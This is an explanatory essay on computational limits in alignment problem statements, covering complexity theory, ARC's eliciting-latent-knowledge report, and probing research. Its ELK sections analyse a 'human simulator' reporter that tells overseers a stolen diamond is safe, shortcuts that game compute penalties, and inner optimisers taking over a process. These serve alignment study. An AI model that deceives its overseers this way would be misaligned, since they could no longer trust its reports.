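# Computational efficiency requirements in formal alignment problems

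## Why a problem statement needs a limit on computation

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Part of the field works on formal problems, in which a researcher specifies what a procedure receives, what it must produce and what counts as success, then looks for such a procedure or a proof that none exists. Many of these problem statements include a resource bound, a limit on the time, memory, data or outside help the procedure may use. Meeting this bound is often most of the difficulty, even though it can look like an engineering detail.

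Suppose a network reads 100-bit inputs, and its developers want to know whether it ever produces a particular unwanted output. There are 2^100 possible inputs, or about 10^30. Brute force, which means running the network on every input, is certain to give the right answer. But at a billion runs a second it would take about 4×10^13 years, roughly three thousand times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster would still need 40 million years, and adding 20 bits to the input would cancel that gain. So although brute force solves the problem in principle, it takes too long for developers to learn anything about the network from it.

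### Trivial problems and meaningless ones

Without a limit on computation, a problem can become trivial, because exhaustive search or full simulation can solve it without addressing the difficulty its author had in mind. For example, if the task is to predict whether an AI agent will cause harm in some situation, a procedure with unlimited computation can run a copy of the agent in a copy of the situation and check whether harm occurs.

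An example from before AI safety shows how a time limit can make an easy problem hard. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would decide any mathematical statement, and in the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that there is none. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) retells a 1956 letter in which Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann about a smaller question: does a statement have a proof of at most n symbols? Without a time limit, this is easy to solve. If each symbol is one bit, a computer can check all 2^n strings, though for n = 1000 this would take longer than the stars will last. Gödel wanted to know whether a machine could do it in a number of steps proportional to n or n², because such a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. If the limit can be any fixed power of n, his question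 is now known as the P versus NP problem.

Aaronson's second case is a table of every possible conversation up to 10^20 bits long, each with a suitable next reply. A program that consults the table would pass any test of conversation. Because the table is finite, no theorem about what computers can do in principle rules the program out, but the table is far too big to fit in the observable universe. Anyone arguing that machines cannot hold a conversation therefore has to appeal to limits on resources.

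Without a limit on computation, a problem can also become meaningless if it relies on a distinction that exists only for limited reasoners. The usual example is the distinction between knowing a fact and being able to compute it. Standard epistemic logic, the formal theory of knowledge, treats a person who accepts the axioms of arithmetic as knowing every theorem that follows from them, however long the proof. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, Jaakko Hintikka objected in 1962, in the book that set out the theory, that a person may know p and fail to see that p entails q, particularly when both are complicated. The rule is harmless for an unlimited reasoner, who works out all the consequences at once. But if every reasoner is unlimited, nobody can know the axioms without knowing the theorem, and a problem about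 someone who does is meaningless.

Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but few can say offhand what the prime factors of 1591 are, although the two answers contain the same information. Aaronson suggests that knowing often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in reasonable time. People learn such a method for multiplying at school but have nothing comparable for factoring. Aaronson also considers p′, the next prime after 2^43112609 − 1, which was the largest known prime when he wrote. This description specifies exactly one number, and a simple program would eventually print its digits, yet nobody would call p′ a known prime. The two primes differ in this respect only because of how long it takes to compute their digits. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, depends on this distinction.

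The problem is worse when one system reads information out of another. Some philosophers have argued that a waterfall can be said to compute chess moves, because its states can be labelled to match any process. Aaronson answers that whoever produces the labels has to work out the chess moves to do so. He conjectures that the labelling program would play just as well without the waterfall. Complexity theorists face a similar problem when they compare the difficulty of two tasks, so they require the translation between the tasks to run on a machine too weak to solve either one alone. The same worry applies to a decoder, a function that reads information from a neural network's internal activations, because the decoder may be computing the information itself. "Usable information" is one attempt to define information with the decoder's limits included.

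### Growth rates and what they leave out

Theorists usually state limits on computation as growth rates. Let n be the size of the problem, such as the number of input bits. An amount of computation is O(n²), read "order n squared", if some fixed multiple of n² exceeds it for all large enough n. For example, 3n² + 50 is O(n²) because 4n² is larger from n = 8 onwards. But n³/1000 is not O(n²), because for any fixed multiple c, it exceeds c·n² once n passes 1000c.

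An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n. An exponential running time is multiplied by a fixed factor each time n grows by one. At n = 10 the difference hardly matters, since n² is 100 and 2^n is 1024. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2^n is about 10^30.

Theorists call a program "efficient" or "feasible" if it runs in polynomial time. One reason is that a polynomial-time program that calls another polynomial-time program still runs in polynomial time. Another is that reasonable designs of computer can simulate one another with only a polynomial slowdown, so the classification does not depend on the hardware. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists some awkward results of this convention. A method that takes 2^1000·n steps counts as feasible, while one that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps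 counts as infeasible, even though at n = 10 million it takes only about a thousand steps and a method that takes n² steps would take 10^14.

Describing the running time as O(n) is correct but leaves out the part that matters, the hidden constant 2^1000. Smaller constants matter too. Suppose one method takes 10^6·n steps and another takes n². The first has the better growth rate, but it is faster only when n is above 10^6, the crossover point, where each takes 10^12 steps. At n = 1000, the first takes a billion steps and the second a million. For someone whose problems never get bigger than that, the second method is always faster despite its worse growth rate. Universal search is the extreme case, with a growth rate as good as any method's and an enormous constant.

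Aaronson concedes that a huge constant can make any asymptotic statement irrelevant, but argues that this happens rarely, so growth rates have "explanatory force until proven otherwise". His argument is reasonable for algorithms that people run on problems of many sizes, but it seems weaker for a question about one particular network, which has one size. In his own example, perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take 10^60 steps, which is formally a constant because the board never grows. By the same reasoning, the 10^30 runs in the opening example would count as constant time.

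### Verifiers and advice

Checking an answer can take far less computation than finding it. A verifier is an algorithm that reads an object and an advice string, which is extra text meant to help, and then accepts or rejects. Given the number 1591 and the string "43", a verifier can confirm with a single division that 1591 is not prime. For the question about the network, the advice string is a 100-bit input, and the verifier runs the network once to check whether it outputs X. The verifier in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), a study of networks with very few neurons per layer, does this with a guessed input. If someone supplies the right input, one run replaces 10^30 runs.

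NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a polynomial-time verifier can check given a short advice string. The hardest problems in the class are NP-complete, and a polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for all. Nearly all theorists expect that no such method exists. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. It proves that deciding whether some input between 0 and 1 makes such a network's output meet a given condition is NP-complete even with only four neurons per layer, provided the network can have many layers. With one neuron per layer, the problem is easy. Narrowing a network therefore does little to make it easier to check. These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be much easier.

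Safety work more often needs to show that no input produces X. A single input that produces X is enough to prove the danger, but proving that none exists can be harder. Bournez and colleagues showed that the corresponding problem is coNP-complete. This implies that every true claim of this kind has a short, quickly checkable proof only if the same holds for every problem in coNP, which theorists also doubt.

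In complexity theory, "advice" is a string that may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. For example, the twelve primes from 2 to 37 can serve as advice for the Miller–Rabin test, a fast check for primality. The test can wrongly report a composite number as prime if it uses too few trial numbers, but with those twelve it is right about every number of up to 64 bits. Alignment researchers use the word more loosely, for text about one particular network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to detect structure as training adds it to a model and to turn that structure into advice for an algorithm that estimates how often the model will fail catastrophically. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation used as advice may be as large as the network and just as unreadable to humans.

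Some limit on length is still necessary, because a long enough string could list the network's output on all 2^100 inputs. But a limit on length is not sufficient, because a single bit can hold the answer to "does this network ever output X?", and finding that answer may have taken 10^30 runs of the network. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a discussion of ARC's programme, describes a setting that avoids this problem by requiring the advice to be learned alongside the training process, with the same compute budget as the training.

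### What to bound, and against what

If a problem statement limits only one resource, a solution can meet the limit by using more of another. The table lists the resources that a problem statement can limit, with an example of what each makes possible when it is unlimited.

| Resource | What an unlimited supply permits |
|---|---|
| Training compute | Training every possible network of a certain size and keeping the best |
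| Running time | Running the network on all 2^100 inputs |
| Memory | Storing the answer for every input, about 10^29 bytes at one bit each |
| Data | A labelled example of every case that will ever come up, so that nothing has to generalise |
| Human time | People who study each output for as long as they like |
| Length of advice | An "explanation" that is really a complete table of answers |
| Cost of finding the advice | Brute force done beforehand, with only the result handed over |

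Safety researchers usually measure these costs against a baseline, such as the same model trained without the safety method, because a developer might not use a method that costs far more than the unsafe alternative. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, adds that competition makes developers even less likely to use such a method because they cannot afford large extra costs.

Overhead is the computation a method uses beyond the baseline. For a safety method, people also call it the alignment tax, though that term often covers more than computation. LessWrong's *alignment tax* includes developer time and lost performance, and *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* counts the delay before a company can release the model. A method that generates two answers to every request and keeps the better one doubles the computation needed to run the model, an overhead of 100%. If it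 generates four answers on a tenth of requests and one on the rest, it uses 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the baseline computation, an overhead of 30%.

A bound relative to the baseline can allow an added amount, a multiple or a polynomial function of the baseline, and these differ greatly. If the unmodified model uses 10^12 operations per answer, on hardware that performs 10^15 per second, an answer takes one millisecond. An allowance of 10^9 extra operations adds 0.1% to that time. A bound of twice the baseline allows two milliseconds. A polynomial bound may allow the square of the baseline, or 10^24 operations, which would take about 32 years per answer. Added amounts also suit computation that the developer performs only once. For example, 10^20 operations of extra training, spread over a billion answers, add 10^11 operations to each, or 10%.

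## Eliciting latent knowledge, with and without a compute budget

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is hardest when a model has knowledge that its developers cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for ARC, posed the problem and compared the compute a solution needs against a baseline. Compute matters in the report because a solution must use little enough to compete with an ordinary model, and because a penalty on computation might also steer training towards an honest model.

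### The SmartVault and its two reporters

Christiano and colleagues imagine the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with sensors and actuators too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is the predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge some of these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video scores best.

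The best-looking video may come from a bad plan, such as one that replaces the diamond with a fake or interferes with the camera. If the predictor gets the video right in such a case, its internal computation must somehow reflect the tampering, because the tampering is why the camera shows a diamond. People watching the video see only a diamond, so they would like to ask whether the real one is still on its pedestal and get an answer that draws on that computation.

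The simplest approach is to attach a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation, and train it to answer questions. Developers can only supply answers they are sure of, so they would train it on easy cases, such as footage of a vault run by a weak AI, where any attempt at tampering is obvious. They would hope that the reporter also answers honestly in cases they cannot understand.

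Christiano and colleagues construct a case where this could fail. Suppose the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, with rules for how the probability of each one depends on others. Inference means working out the unknown nodes from the known ones. The predictor's net might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. A person's net might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

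The reporter could then turn out to be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's inferences into the person's terms. For example, it could go through the points in space until it finds the diamond and set the person's node to match. Or the reporter could be a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from only the actions and the predicted video, and gives that as its answer.

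The training set contains only cases where people can tell what happened, so both reporters answer every training question correctly. They have the same loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. If the labels include some human mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces them. The two reporters differ only in cases that would fool people, which are the cases the developers care about.

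In ARC's method, a "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker" looks for a plausible case in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. ARC rejects the strategy if the breaker finds even one such case, however unlikely, so a rejected strategy might still work on most real models.

### The problem statement and its cost clauses

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues state the problem more exactly. The baseline, which they call the unaligned benchmark, consists of an architecture M with adjustable parameters, a loss function, and an optimisation algorithm that finds parameters with a low loss. A solution consists of a modified architecture M⁺ and a modified training procedure. M⁺ has the same inputs and outputs as M, except that it can also answer a question in natural language once it has produced everything else. The solution has to meet four conditions:

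1. Training M⁺ takes "a similar amount of computation" to training M.
2. The trained M⁺ runs in similar time to the trained M.
3. When nobody asks a question, M⁺ has a similar loss to M.
4. When somebody asks a question, M⁺ does not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer.

The fourth condition is the goal, and the other three limit what a developer may sacrifice to reach it. Without the limit on training, developers could use a thousand times the benchmark's compute budget to teach people everything the predictor has learned. Without the limit on running time, answering each question could take years of investigation. The condition on loss, which concerns performance rather than computation, excludes, for example, training the model to predict what people would predict instead of what will happen. A model trained that way would no longer know much that people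 don't, so there would be little to elicit. None of the conditions limits data or human time.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* has no formal definition of "knows" and relies on human judgement in clear cases. In the report, one sign that a model knows a fact is a feature of its computation that reliably tracks the fact and lowers the loss because it does so. In the SmartVault example, a feature that tracks tampering would qualify if the predictor relies on it to predict the video correctly.

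They also do not quantify "similar". They ask for a solution that uses "only a small amount more computation" than training the benchmark, and they add in a footnote that the computation should ideally scale sublinearly with the benchmark's. This presumably refers to the extra computation, since the total includes training a model about as good as the benchmark. If training the benchmark takes C operations and the solution adds C^0.9, the overhead is 1% at C = 10^20 and 0.1% at C = 10^30. But 1000·C^0.9 is also sublinear, and it gives an overhead of 1000% at C = 10^20 and 100% at C = 10^30. Sublinear growth therefore does not guarantee a small overhead, so the request for only a small amount of extra computation is still necessary.

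### What the training budget excludes

Better training data may not be enough to separate the two reporters. Christiano and colleagues first consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people, and then label what really happened. But a reporter could match these labels by simulating someone with ordinary human concepts who thinks harder than the observers did and spots the operator's tricks. This reporter would still miss tampering that relies on something no human understands.

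Their next strategy is to have AI assistants improve people's understanding. They use "doing science" to mean everything people do to understand the world better, from reading books to running experiments. They assume, generously, that developers can train assistants that speed this up and describe the results honestly. If people end up understanding whatever the predictor understands, they can correctly label cases of very sophisticated tampering. A reporter that simulates these better-informed people would then give the same answers about the diamond as a direct translator.

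The counterexample is that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the parameters in a direction that reduces the loss, whether or not anybody understands the result. Science proceeds by changes that people can follow, so there is no particular reason to expect both to produce the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. The paper's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train than a future AlphaFold that only predicts the shape.

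Suppose that training the predictor takes 10^25 operations and that doing enough science to match it takes 10^27. Developers who may use 10% more compute than the benchmark have 10^24 operations for science, a thousandth of what they need. People then understand less than the predictor does, and the training data cannot distinguish an honest reporter from one that simulates the best-informed people this much science could produce. If the vault later tampers with the camera in a way that even those people would miss, the simulating reporter will say that the diamond is safe.

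This argument works only under a compute budget, because developers with 10^27 operations available could finish the science. Cotra also ties the argument to a compute budget in a comment on ARC's announcement of the report. A robber might use technology that people could not understand within the compute budget for training, even if the AI tried to explain it. The reporter would still have to reveal that the diamond was gone, because people can understand that.

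Even under a compute budget, the counterexample describes a possibility that no one has demonstrated. Christiano and colleagues accept that a builder could defeat it with a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can.

The same objection came up in ARC's contest for solutions. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a reader suggested rewarding the predictor for using concepts that people recognise, so that there would be less to translate. The reply was that the most efficient concepts might be incomprehensible, in which case a developer who left out this reward would have a better predictor. The proposal might still work in practice if the loss of performance were small and developers agreed to accept it, but ARC wanted a solution that did not need such an agreement.

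The reader then asked why this objection did not rule out every proposal, since honesty always seemed to require replacing something fast with something slower. The answer was that training the reporter takes much less compute than training the predictor. If it takes about 10% as much, doubling the reporter's compute raises the overhead only from 10% to 20%. Changing how the predictor learns could add much more, so in practice the compute budget mainly rules out changes to the predictor's training.

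Christiano and colleagues also consider searching directly for the change to people's Bayes net that would most improve their predictions, an approach called imitative generalisation. The search could use the same computation as the benchmark, which might close the gap between science and gradient descent. But the best net might have no node for "diamond" or "robber", in which case people could not use it to answer questions about either. More computation would not obviously help, since a longer search might find an equally unfamiliar net.

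The authors compare this to receiving the source code of a simulation of our own universe. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover its rules by ordinary science, but perhaps only a few years to work out which parts of the code correspond to familiar objects. The authors do drop the time limit for this step. They want to describe how a team could recognise the right correspondence given enough time, although they do not expect anyone to have time to run the procedure. They hope this description would help to define a loss function for training the reporter within the budget.

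### ELK-unlimited

A reader of *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked whether ARC considered "ELK-unlimited" solved, since the report's counterexample to AI-assisted science depends on the compute budget. ELK-unlimited is ELK without the requirement that a solution use about as much compute as the benchmark. The reader suspected that it was still open, because most of the counterexamples they thought of had little to do with compute.

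The reply tentatively agreed that helping people understand more probably would not work anyway, at least not without a lot of further work, although the counterexamples were less obvious and "get weirder". One difficulty is that the training data is still finite, and there was no scheme for collecting it. However well people understand the world, a reporter can fit every case they label and behave differently on the next one.

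It is also unclear whether unlimited deliberation would discover everything. The reply discusses HCH, a hypothetical setup in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in turn. Even with endless time, HCH might never find some of the facts that gradient descent finds. Guaranteeing that it would find them all seems close to solving ELK, so a strategy that assumes this guarantee leaves much of the problem for the people and their assistants to solve.

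The last difficulty is that optimisers with goals of their own could arise inside such a large process and take it over. A limit on compute may help here. The reply has no way to deal with these optimisers without some competitiveness requirement, though perhaps a weaker one than ARC's. One possible reason is that an inefficient process gives an advantage to any more efficient optimiser that arises inside it.

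Another reader asked for a strategy that would work for arbitrarily capable AI and whose only drawback was the resources it required. The reply was that no such strategy was known and that finding one would probably be most of the way to a full solution. The obvious resource-intensive option, training a model to predict human predictions, gives up the superhuman ability that makes ELK necessary.

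ELK therefore differs from the question of whether a network ever produces a particular output, which brute force can answer because each run shows whether the output occurred. With unlimited computation, developers could train every possible reporter and keep those with perfect scores, but the human simulator would be among them, and no test in the data would remove it. Dropping the budget removes the known counterexample to AI-assisted science but doesn't prove that the strategy works. The forum replies don't prove that it fails either, because they are informal guesses.

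### Computation time as a way to select the honest reporter

Because the two reporters agree on the training data, developers might try to separate them by how much work they do. They could train the reporter to minimise

error on the questions + λ × computation time,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two reporters make no errors, the faster one has the lower total.

Penalising computation may favour honesty only when the predictor is small enough. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to do inference in a person's entire Bayes net, while the direct translator only looks up the relevant part of the predictor's. But the translator's work may grow with the size of the predictor, while the simulator's depends mainly on the size of the human net. Suppose the human simulator always takes 10^9 operations, and the translator takes one operation for every ten nodes in the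 predictor's net. The two then take the same number of operations when the predictor has 10^10 nodes. With 10^13 nodes, the translator takes 10^12 operations, a thousand times as many as the simulator, so the penalty selects the dishonest reporter.

The translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done in its own net. A human simulator that draws the best conclusions it can has to do difficult inference in the human net from scratch. If that work grows as the AI gets more capable, reuse could let the translator use less compute than the human simulator at every model size.

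The counterexample is that the training questions may not require difficult inference. Neither reporter can decode an encrypted message, for instance, so including one does not help distinguish them. If a modest amount of inference is enough to answer every question the translator can answer, the simulator's compute use stays fixed and the translator eventually uses more. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less conclusive than the earlier ones, because someone might construct a training set on which reuse saves enough time.

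A more precise case uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. People see only the number of live cells in each 1000-by-1000 block, and think in terms of objects that move and collide. The translator has to match an object's pattern cell by cell, so its time grows in proportion to the number of cells. The argument assumes that people's observations become coarser as the objects get larger, so the simulator's time grows more slowly than the translator's. The translator is therefore slower for large enough objects, but the argument compares only growth rates and doesn't give the size at which this happens.

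A different penalty counts the predictor's computation as well as the reporter's own. The predictor computes the final video last, so the penalty for a reporter that reads the video includes all the computation that came before it. A direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond, while the human simulator also needs the predictor to compute whether a later clue on camera would reveal the theft.

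Counting the reporter's own computation is essential. Otherwise, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, which require no computation, and rederive everything else itself. It would then no longer be reporting anything the predictor had worked out. Decoders powerful enough to compute the answers themselves have the same problem.

Even with both penalties, a dishonest shortcut may take less computation than honest reporting. Suppose a robber first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, then steals the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera has been compromised, we can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will steal it. A reporter can therefore finish sooner if it says "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe so, instead of waiting for the truth. If this shortcut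 ever saves time in training, the penalty will favor it.

The authors see more promise in comparing the reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose a harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly reading one part of a computer's memory, helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering after this action and a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People would give each explanation a 1% chance. A human simulator splits the predictor's 50% according to the people's view, reporting a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, but almost never both. Independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time, so this pattern is suspicious and developers could penalise it. The direct translator does not produce it.

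A dishonest reporter could hide the pattern by adjusting its answers, but it would need to know where people's expectations are wrong. Running the predictor on several more inputs to find out would take a lot of compute, so honesty might be the policy that needs the least. The counterexample supposes a model of intermediate size. If the human net has N nodes and the predictor's net has 10^12·N, a net with 2N nodes might reveal many of the same human errors. Running it a thousand times would take roughly as much compute as running 2000N nodes, far less than a translator would need if it had to examine even a millionth of the predictor's nodes.

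A reader of *Prizes for ELK proposals* doubted that doubling the human net would reveal most of what a net 10^12 times larger would. The reply was that the larger net might not predict much better, and that a dishonest reporter only needs to correct the largest and most suspicious patterns. The answer depends on how fast prediction improves with size, which neither side had measured. Christiano and colleagues call their own argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight".

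### The problem since 2021

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in its early 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, totalling $274,000. ARC's later approach to ELK depended on formalising the presumption that quantities are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. This is also an open problem, and it led to ARC's work on estimating what networks do.

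Recent papers keep the two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, but tend to leave out the compute budget. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, in the hope that the model will later behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. The paper uses both reporters to explain ELK but defines the problem without limiting computation.

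Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal version. They ask for a training strategy that produces an agent able to answer questions about its environment, and the agent must be both "robustly capable" and honest. Robustly capable means that it acts optimally however the environment's probabilities change. An honest answer to a question about a variable Y is the value y that the agent itself considers most probable given what it observes:

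Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations) for every other value y′.

Robust capability replaces ARC's condition on loss and is stricter, but nothing replaces the conditions on training and running time. The paper mentions in a footnote that an AI might draw better conclusions than people because it has more compute, but then sets this aside and assumes that every agent makes the best possible use of what it believes.

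Some training strategies provably cannot guarantee honesty, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. This holds for any strategy that is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, provided the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training. Such a strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. The proof does not depend on the amount of computation used, so extra computation cannot make such a strategy guarantee honesty while the evaluator remains fallible.

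The theorem does not settle ELK-unlimited, because unlimited science might produce an evaluator who never makes mistakes, and the forum reply left open whether it would. The theorem also does not rule out penalties on computation, since a strategy that prefers faster agents is not indifferent between them. Friedl and colleagues represent an agent as a mapping from situations to policies, with no running time, so stating such a penalty in their framework would require adding a measure of how much computation an agent uses.

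## Probes and decoders powerful enough to compute the answer themselves

To support a claim that a network represents some fact, researchers usually use a decoder that reads the fact from the network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce on a given input. A probe is a decoder, usually a small one, trained on examples with known answers. But activations tend to preserve most of the input, so a powerful enough decoder, like the reporter in ELK, can work out the answer even if the network never did.

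### Playing chess with a waterfall

The waterfall that supposedly computes chess moves is the extreme case, in which the decoder does all the computation. Suppose the waterfall can start in any of n states, and physics takes each starting state sᵢ to a different final state tᵢ. For any rearrangement σ of the numbers 1 to n, we can label sᵢ as i and tᵢ as σ(i), and under these labels the waterfall computes σ. If σ takes 1, 2, 3 to 3, 1, 2, for example, the three final states get the labels 3, 1 and 2. With enough states, σ could represent a chess program. Some philosophers conclude that what a system computes always depends on an outside observer.

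Aaronson replies that the labelling has to find the moves, and he adds that the way people write a problem down can also hide work. If everyone wrote whole numbers as lists of their prime factors, factoring would be trivial, but only because whoever wrote a number down would already have factored it.

Complexity theorists need their rule about weak translating machines to define the hardest problems in P, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The natural definition is a problem that every other problem in P reduces to, meaning that a program that can look up answers to it could solve any of the others. But if that program may run for polynomial time, it can ignore those answers and solve the other problem by itself, so every problem in P counts as hardest. One standard fix limits the program's working memory to about log n bits for an input of n bits.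 For a million-bit input, that is a small multiple of 20 bits, far too little to store the input. Theorists believe but have not proved that such a program cannot solve every problem in P without the answers.

### Why Shannon information does not help

One might hope to avoid the decoder altogether by measuring how much information the activations hold. Claude Shannon's theory measures uncertainty about a quantity Y by its entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), in bits. The information that X holds about Y is the reduction in entropy from learning X:

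I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

The data processing inequality limits what computation can do to this quantity. For any function g,

I(g(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

A network's activations are a function of its input, so they cannot contain more Shannon information about anything than the input does. Suppose the input X is a product of two primes, such as 1591, and Y is its smaller prime factor, in this case 37. X determines Y, so H(Y | X) = 0 and the input already contains all the information about Y. The activations of a network that copies its input forward therefore contain as much information about Y as those of a network that factors it.

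Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the inequality to BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the whole sentence. Suppose no two sentences get the same vectors. Then some function recovers the sentence S from BERT(S), and applying the inequality twice gives, for any grammatical property T,

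I(S; T) ≥ I(BERT(S); T) ≥ I(S; T).

The two quantities are therefore equal. The assumption is mild if one ignores rounding, because there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors. Even vectors chosen at random would almost surely satisfy it. So by Shannon's measure, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, and so do the vectors of an untrained network that keeps its inputs distinct.

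### Usable information

Shannon's measure assumes that whoever receives the information has unlimited computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced this ideal receiver with a set V of permitted predictors. Each predictor f takes x and returns a probability for every possible y, written f[x](y). It can also make a prediction with no input, written f[∅](y). The uncertainty left after seeing X is the average penalty that the best permitted predictor suffers:

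H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)].

The usable information from X to Y is the improvement over predicting without X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

V must also allow predictors to ignore X, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, the formula gives Shannon information. Suppose instead that V is smaller, Y is a fair coin flip, and the best predictor in V always assigns probability 0.9 to the correct side. Using X then reduces the penalty from 1 bit to −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits, so X holds about 0.85 bits of usable information.

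Unlike Shannon information, usable information can increase when someone processes the data. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which a human reader can't use until someone decrypts it. In a two-bit version, the message m and the key k are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The encrypted message c is 0 if m and k are equal and 1 if they differ. The decoder receives both k and c, and V contains only predictors that read one of the two bits.

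| | Before decryption: (k, c) | After decryption: (k, m) |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon information about m | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Best prediction from one bit | 50% for each value | Certain |
| Usable information about m | 1 − 1 = 0 bits | 1 − 0 = 1 bit |

Before decryption, the key k and the ciphertext c are each independent of the message m, so a predictor that sees only one of them can do no better than guess. A linear probe, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, gets 0 bits of information about m even from k and c together. Comparing k with c recovers m, and even the weakest predictor can then read the result. In this sense, a network that decrypts messages makes information usable to a decoder that could not extract it from the input.

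Usable information is also asymmetric. If V contains the predictors that run in polynomial time, two large primes hold plenty of usable information about their product, but the product probably holds almost none about the primes. All these statements depend on V, and the theory does not determine which V to use.

### Control tasks and the case for large probes

Before usable information was defined, probing researchers debated the same question by asking how complex a probe should be. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tried to measure how much a probe could do alone. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from a set of 45 tags, using the word's vector from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe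 to predict that tag. A probe could learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1000 neurons got 97.3% of the real tags right, but also 92.8% of the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe's score is therefore little evidence about ELMo, since that probe could learn almost any labelling of the words. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten neurons lowered its accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

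Selectivity could also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may score higher simply because it makes each word's identity easier to read.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that limits on probes are artificial. Any probe q gives a lower bound on the information in the vectors R,

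I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where H_q is the probe's average penalty. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should always use the best one they can train, however large. On this view it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes grammar or the probe has learned it, because for Shannon information the two are the same. They also saw no reason to punish memorising, which is part of knowing a language, and pointed out that a simple lookup table solves the control task about as well as anything can.

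But their own theorem implies that a perfect probe reveals facts about the language and nothing about BERT. They accepted this, and proposed comparing BERT with a control that discards the context and keeps only the word. For English parts of speech, uncertainty fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and to 0.39 with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages they tested. In Turkish the estimated gain was −0.13 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, because discarding context cannot add information. The probes had failed to extract everything from a limited training set. This made it hard to avoid the notion of ease of extraction, which Pimentel and colleagues urged others to define but did not define themselves.

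Control tasks also have problems when the probe is itself a pretrained language model. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one such probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. This made it appear to be the least selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone.

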